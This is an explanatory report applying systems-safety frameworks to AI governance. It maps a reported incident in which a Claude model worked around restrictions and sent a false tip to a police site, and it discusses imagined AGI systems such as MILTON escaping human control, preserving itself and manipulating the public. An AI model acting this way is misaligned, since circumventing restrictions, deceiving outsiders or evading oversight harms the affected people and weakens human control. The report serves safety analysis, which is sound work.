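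One such incident became public in October 2026, when Anthropic (October 2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, and The Business Times (October 2026), in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, reported that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

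The map below places these facts on Rasmussen's levels. It was made for this report, without involvement from Read's group. "Empty" means no contribution from that level is publicly established.

| Level | Known facts | Control or feedback missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Empty | Unknown |
| Regulators and associations | Empty | Unknown |
| Company | Anthropic allowed live internet access in internal evaluations, and later suspended it for all of them | No effective barrier between the model and the police site; late detection and late notice to the police |
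| Management | Empty | Unknown who approved the access or had to review the records |
| Staff | Empty | Unknown whether anybody was watching at the time |
| Work | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | Nothing stopped the model before it submitted the tip |

The police have no obvious place on this map. They are a public body, but they did not control Anthropic's work and were only affected by it.

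In STAMP's terms, the safety constraint was that a model must not send false information to people outside the company. Anthropic was the controller, and its control actions included granting internet access and restricting what Claude could do with it. The feedback was whatever record would have revealed the tip, and about two months passed before it reached someone who acted on it. Until then, Anthropic could not correct the problem or warn the police.

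Read told Flight Safety Australia that an administrative control is never as effective as one built into the environment, because a crew under time pressure can read out a checklist without acting on it. Telling a model to leave real websites alone is an administrative control. After the incidents, Anthropic chose a control built into the environment by cutting off access to the live internet.

Preventing another false tip was mostly an engineering problem with an engineering fix, and the other rows of the map add little there. They matter more for the two-month delay. Blocking network access leaves open who reviews the records of a test, how soon an affected outsider must hear about a failure, and whether anyone independent checks. Those decisions belong to managers, the company and possibly the law. However, the empty rows are not evidence that anyone at those levels made a mistake. Anthropic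 called the impact of the incidents minimal, and this one is useful mainly as a near miss to study.

### Delay and the role of the law

Three US states have passed laws that require some of this feedback. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report certain incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), explains that SB 315 is the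 first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect in July 2026. California's was, but a false tip marked as spam was not necessarily an incident Anthropic had to report under it.

The dates illustrate a common objection to this approach, that laws and standards move too slowly for AI. *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, which Read coauthored, accepts that governments' controls can be out of date before they are fully in place. Leveson treats such delays as a basic weakness of control loops, because a controller acting on old information may give an order that no longer suits the system. Her answer is to move responsibility down to people who get information sooner. When technology changes quickly, these people have to add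 to or adapt the controls they receive from above. For AI, this means that companies must carry more of the responsibility.

The Philadelphia case supports part of that answer. Anthropic could decide by itself to suspend internet access for its evaluations, whereas a legislature would have needed months or years. But the delay also occurred within the company, and Boeing's use of its tanker record shows what can happen when a company under business pressure judges its own evidence. Giving companies more responsibility therefore makes outside checks more important.

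Laws can provide those checks without being updated for every new model. A duty to report incidents or admit an auditor can stay the same while the technology changes, much like the goal-setting laws Rasmussen described. Such a law may take years to pass, but once it exists, information can reach a regulator within days.

Incident reporting still depends on somebody noticing the incident. The road study cites a criticism by Gavan Lintern and Peter Kugler that STAMP's hierarchy can encourage micromanagement and a reactive approach to safety, which waits for feedback before dealing with a problem. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten the two months in which nobody knew of one. Shortening that period would take routine checks of what models do during tests, and an auditor could ask to see those checks.

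## Evidence from models of imagined AGI systems

Accident reports and current law cannot show what an AGI would do on the roads or in a war. Read's group does not want to wait for evidence from a real AGI, because its members think that controls designed only after AGI arrived would come too late. McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, point out that road transport has been slow to deal with earlier new technology, including mobile phones. Most studies in the group's 2021 review never described what their AGI would do, which left the group little to build on. It therefore invented two AGI systems, one to manage roads and one to fly combat aircraft, and searched them for risks. Read coauthored both main studies.

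### An AGI in charge of the roads

The road system is MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. In the scenario, a government owns MILTON and introduces it in one Australian state around 2050. It controls automated vehicles, roadside equipment, electronic signs and surveillance systems, on roads still used by cyclists, pedestrians and people driving ordinary cars. Its goals are safety, efficiency, a cleaner environment and affordable transport. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

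The researchers looked for risks using Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork with Broken Links (EAST-BL). It has four steps:

1. List the tasks in the system, and connect those that depend on or influence each other.
2. List the agents, which can be people, organisations or machines, and connect those that communicate.
3. List the information they need, and note which pieces should pass along each connection.
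4. Break the connections by supposing that a piece of information does not arrive, and write down what could follow.

Their model has five main tasks with 37 sub-tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. Read and five other researchers built the networks in a two-day workshop, working partly from the control structure of present-day Australian roads. McLean then broke the connections, and Salmon reviewed the results before the other coauthors did.

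One of these connections runs from managing the AGI, the only main task that humans monitor, to the AGI's own operations. This connection should carry MILTON's objective functions, which define the goals the system has to pursue. If the functions never arrive, MILTON lacks the goals its managers intended. The researchers conclude that it may then choose its own functions and remove itself from human control to achieve its own goals.

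Only part of this follows from the broken connection, because a machine without a goal might do nothing. To get from missing instructions to an escape, the researchers need a theory of how an AGI behaves. They cite Nick Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop sub-goals such as acquiring resources and avoiding deactivation. Analysts can use EAST-BL to find where to ask "what if?", but they have to supply the answers themselves.

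They found 363 risks, 141 from breaks between tasks and 222 from breaks between agents:

| Category | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | None reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
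| MILTON preserves itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to more than 363 because a risk can belong to several categories.

I would not read much into the numbers. Each risk is one piece of information failing to pass along one connection, so splitting "crash and injury data" into two pieces would produce more risks without making the roads more dangerous. Many of the risks are also fairly obvious, for example that roads will be less safe if MILTON receives no crash data. The researchers also coded whether each risk would hold back improvements to MILTON, the road system or both. These codes total 362 and cover nearly every risk, so they don't help anyone choose which risks to tackle first.

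McLean and colleagues say that earlier research on AGI had not identified the risks in the public relations category. They worry that a distrustful public might reject MILTON or even have it removed. But the public's ability to remove MILTON is also a control on it, and an AGI that was very good at public relations would be harder to remove.

The researchers see this danger too. In their model, MILTON probably has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through apps, the media and social media. It might use those channels to spread misinformation, or campaign to get human drivers off the roads. It might also lobby governments or persuade insurers to raise premiums.

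None of this requires a broken connection. The researchers noticed it by measuring which agents were best placed to pass information around the intact network. EAST-BL handles missing information better than false information. If MILTON sends its controllers a false plan, the information has still arrived, so the connection appears to be working.

The study does not set out controls for each level of society, and the researchers say that controls for these risks need further work. Most of the measures they suggest are for developers or the AGI itself:

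- Train the AGI on complete, varied and high-quality data.
- Give it common-sense knowledge and make it robust to missing information.
- Set minimum and maximum priorities for its goals, so that it cannot ignore pollution to shorten journeys.
- Let its human controllers see what it knows, simulates and plans.

They also suggest human oversight of its reasoning. This leaves lawmakers with very little to do, even though the group wants controls from lawmakers down.

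### An AGI-based combat aircraft

For the aircraft, the group added a second method, Work Domain Analysis with Broken Nodes (WDA-BN). Work domain analysis describes a system as a hierarchy, with its purposes at the top, followed by the values people use to judge it, the functions it has to perform, what its equipment can do, and the physical objects. Rasmussen also helped develop this hierarchy, but it is separate from his levels of society. The road researchers had used it to design MILTON.

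In WDA-BN, the analyst picks one item in the hierarchy (a node), assumes it fails, and follows the connections to see what else is affected. As an invented example, suppose the aircraft's purpose is to destroy a target, and one of its values is to avoid harming civilians. If that value fails while everything else works, the aircraft navigates perfectly, identifies the right target and attacks it even in a crowded street.

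In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, an early analysis using WDA-BN, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) concluded that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values or became too intelligent for humans to manage, rather than when it performed poorly. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Summoning the demon?* after applying three methods to the aircraft system. Read is the first author of that paper, so it is the closest of these studies to her own work. The agreement between the papers is weak confirmation, because largely the same people analysed the same kind of imaginary aircraft.

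The main study, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, used both WDA-BN and EAST-BL and sorted the risks into five categories:

- Sub-optimal performance: the system does its job badly.
- Goal alignment: it pursues its goals at the expense of other things people value.
- Super-intelligence: it becomes too intelligent for humans to manage.
- Over-control: this probably refers to restrictions so tight that the system cannot do its job.
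- Enfeeblement: in AI safety writing, this usually means that people lose skills and independence as they hand work over to AI.

The researchers think existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. For the rest, they call for work on new controls on developers, controls inside the AGI and controls in the wider sociotechnical system. The group's project page lists the same three classes.

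They also say that conventional safety management has never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. This seems right for super-intelligence, but goal alignment is more familiar. The company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* also pursued one goal, leaving Zeebrugge early, at the expense of safety. With AGI, the equipment itself would pursue the goal, which is new.

### How far to trust the models

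Researchers who invent a system and then search it for risks are likely to find the ones they already had in mind. MILTON's 41 pieces of information include its "awareness", its plans and its "imagination", so the researchers had assumed it could think for itself before they broke any connections. They also knew from their 2021 review that escape from human control was a leading worry about AGI. Their analysis of MILTON describes that risk in more detail but adds little evidence for it.

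Nobody outside the team checked the road model. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this and say no experts were available because, as far as they knew, nobody was developing an AGI to manage roads. I don't find this very convincing. Ten outside experts had checked the group's control structure for present-day roads, and people like them could have said whether the police or insurers would need the information the model gives them.

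The description of the network has a smaller problem. The researchers say the network included only connections between MILTON and other agents. With 33 agents, that allows at most 64 connections, counting both directions, but they report 546. Perhaps they mapped all the connections and broke only MILTON's. They acknowledge leaving out risks from interactions that don't involve MILTON, such as those between drivers and automated vehicles.

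The biggest problem is that there is no outcome to compare the predictions with. The group could still test its methods without an AGI by giving analysts an early description of a now-common technology, asking them to predict its risks, and comparing their list with what happened. The analysts would need to know little about the technology's later history, which might be hard to arrange. A simpler test would be to give MILTON to two separate teams and see how many risks both find.

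The models are also static, although the systems they describe are supposed to learn and change themselves. A network can show that MILTON's controllers receive its plans today, but not whether they read those plans less carefully each year or whether MILTON finds a new way to reach the public.

McLean has a related doubt about the group's central methods. In the 2023 paper with ten signed answers, he wrote that hierarchical methods such as STAMP may not fit future systems, and proposed network methods and computer simulation as remedies. MILTON illustrates the difficulty. In a control structure, governments control the technology below them and receive feedback from it. If MILTON lobbied ministers and swayed voters, the technology would be controlling the government, not just giving it feedback.

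EAST-BL is already a network method, so the road study follows half of his advice. Simulation could help with the other half by letting agents respond to each other over time. The researchers would still have to guess how MILTON behaves, but they could guess less if they had an existing AI model control simulated traffic and recorded what it did.

### When people have the information and don't act

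*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also uses STAMP, but applies it to a simpler case. It starts with a single control loop in which people, such as employees of a company that provides an AI service, supervise a process that contains an AI.

Many of the scenarios involve an AI that does not follow commands, or controllers who misunderstand its abilities or goals. Another scenario involves people who know they should act but don't. A company may depend on the AI for its income, or an essential service may be unable to run without it. Powerful investors may resist restrictions, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit it has problems.

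Sometimes the people in charge have no adequate rules to enforce, either because the technology has developed faster than regulators can respond or because governments and companies cannot agree on what is safe. People may also drop a good rule after a period without accidents, believing it was unnecessary when they had only been lucky. Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in warning that organisations become complacent, and that controllers' understanding of a system goes out of date as the system changes. They recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes, so that people can spot weakened controls before an accident.

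The scenario about dependence covers a risk that EAST-BL misses. MILTON's controllers might receive every report they need and see that it is planning something dangerous, but still leave it running because the state's traffic would stop without it. An analyst who looked only for missing information would find nothing wrong, because no connection has broken.

Barrett and colleagues have no outcomes to check their approach against either, because they demonstrate it on a hypothetical AI that monitors chats for bomb threats for an intelligence agency. They include the rules that higher levels of management and regulation pass down, but not those levels themselves, so their paper does not test the claim that every level needs controls.

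They say it is an open question whether their approach would work for AGI. They argue that even if an AGI turned out to be impossible to control, a diagram of its controls could help designers realise this in time and not build it.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

The group treated AGI as a future technology. MILTON's 2050 setting matched forecasts at the time, and in 2023 McLean thought AGI might be possible but was a long way off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" three days later.

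Whether they are right depends on the definition of AGI. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, OpenAI defines it as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable jobs. Huang and Nvidia have defined it as AI that gets top scores in professional and standardised tests across a range of fields. Read's group expects AGI to also learn and improve itself.

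AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or specified a test for it, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's organisers warn that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

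Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply but criticises Marcus, because several of the ten abilities he asks for look more like superintelligence. TechSpot (2026) notes that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year and suspects that he was trying to sell chips.

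If Brockman and Huang are right, the group's deadline for designing controls has already passed, and in its two main studies the group was still calling for research on what those controls should be. Even if they are wrong, 2050 looks like a late date to plan for, because a government could put an AI in charge of its roads well before anyone agrees to call it AGI. The government would still have to decide what the AI must report and who can switch it off.
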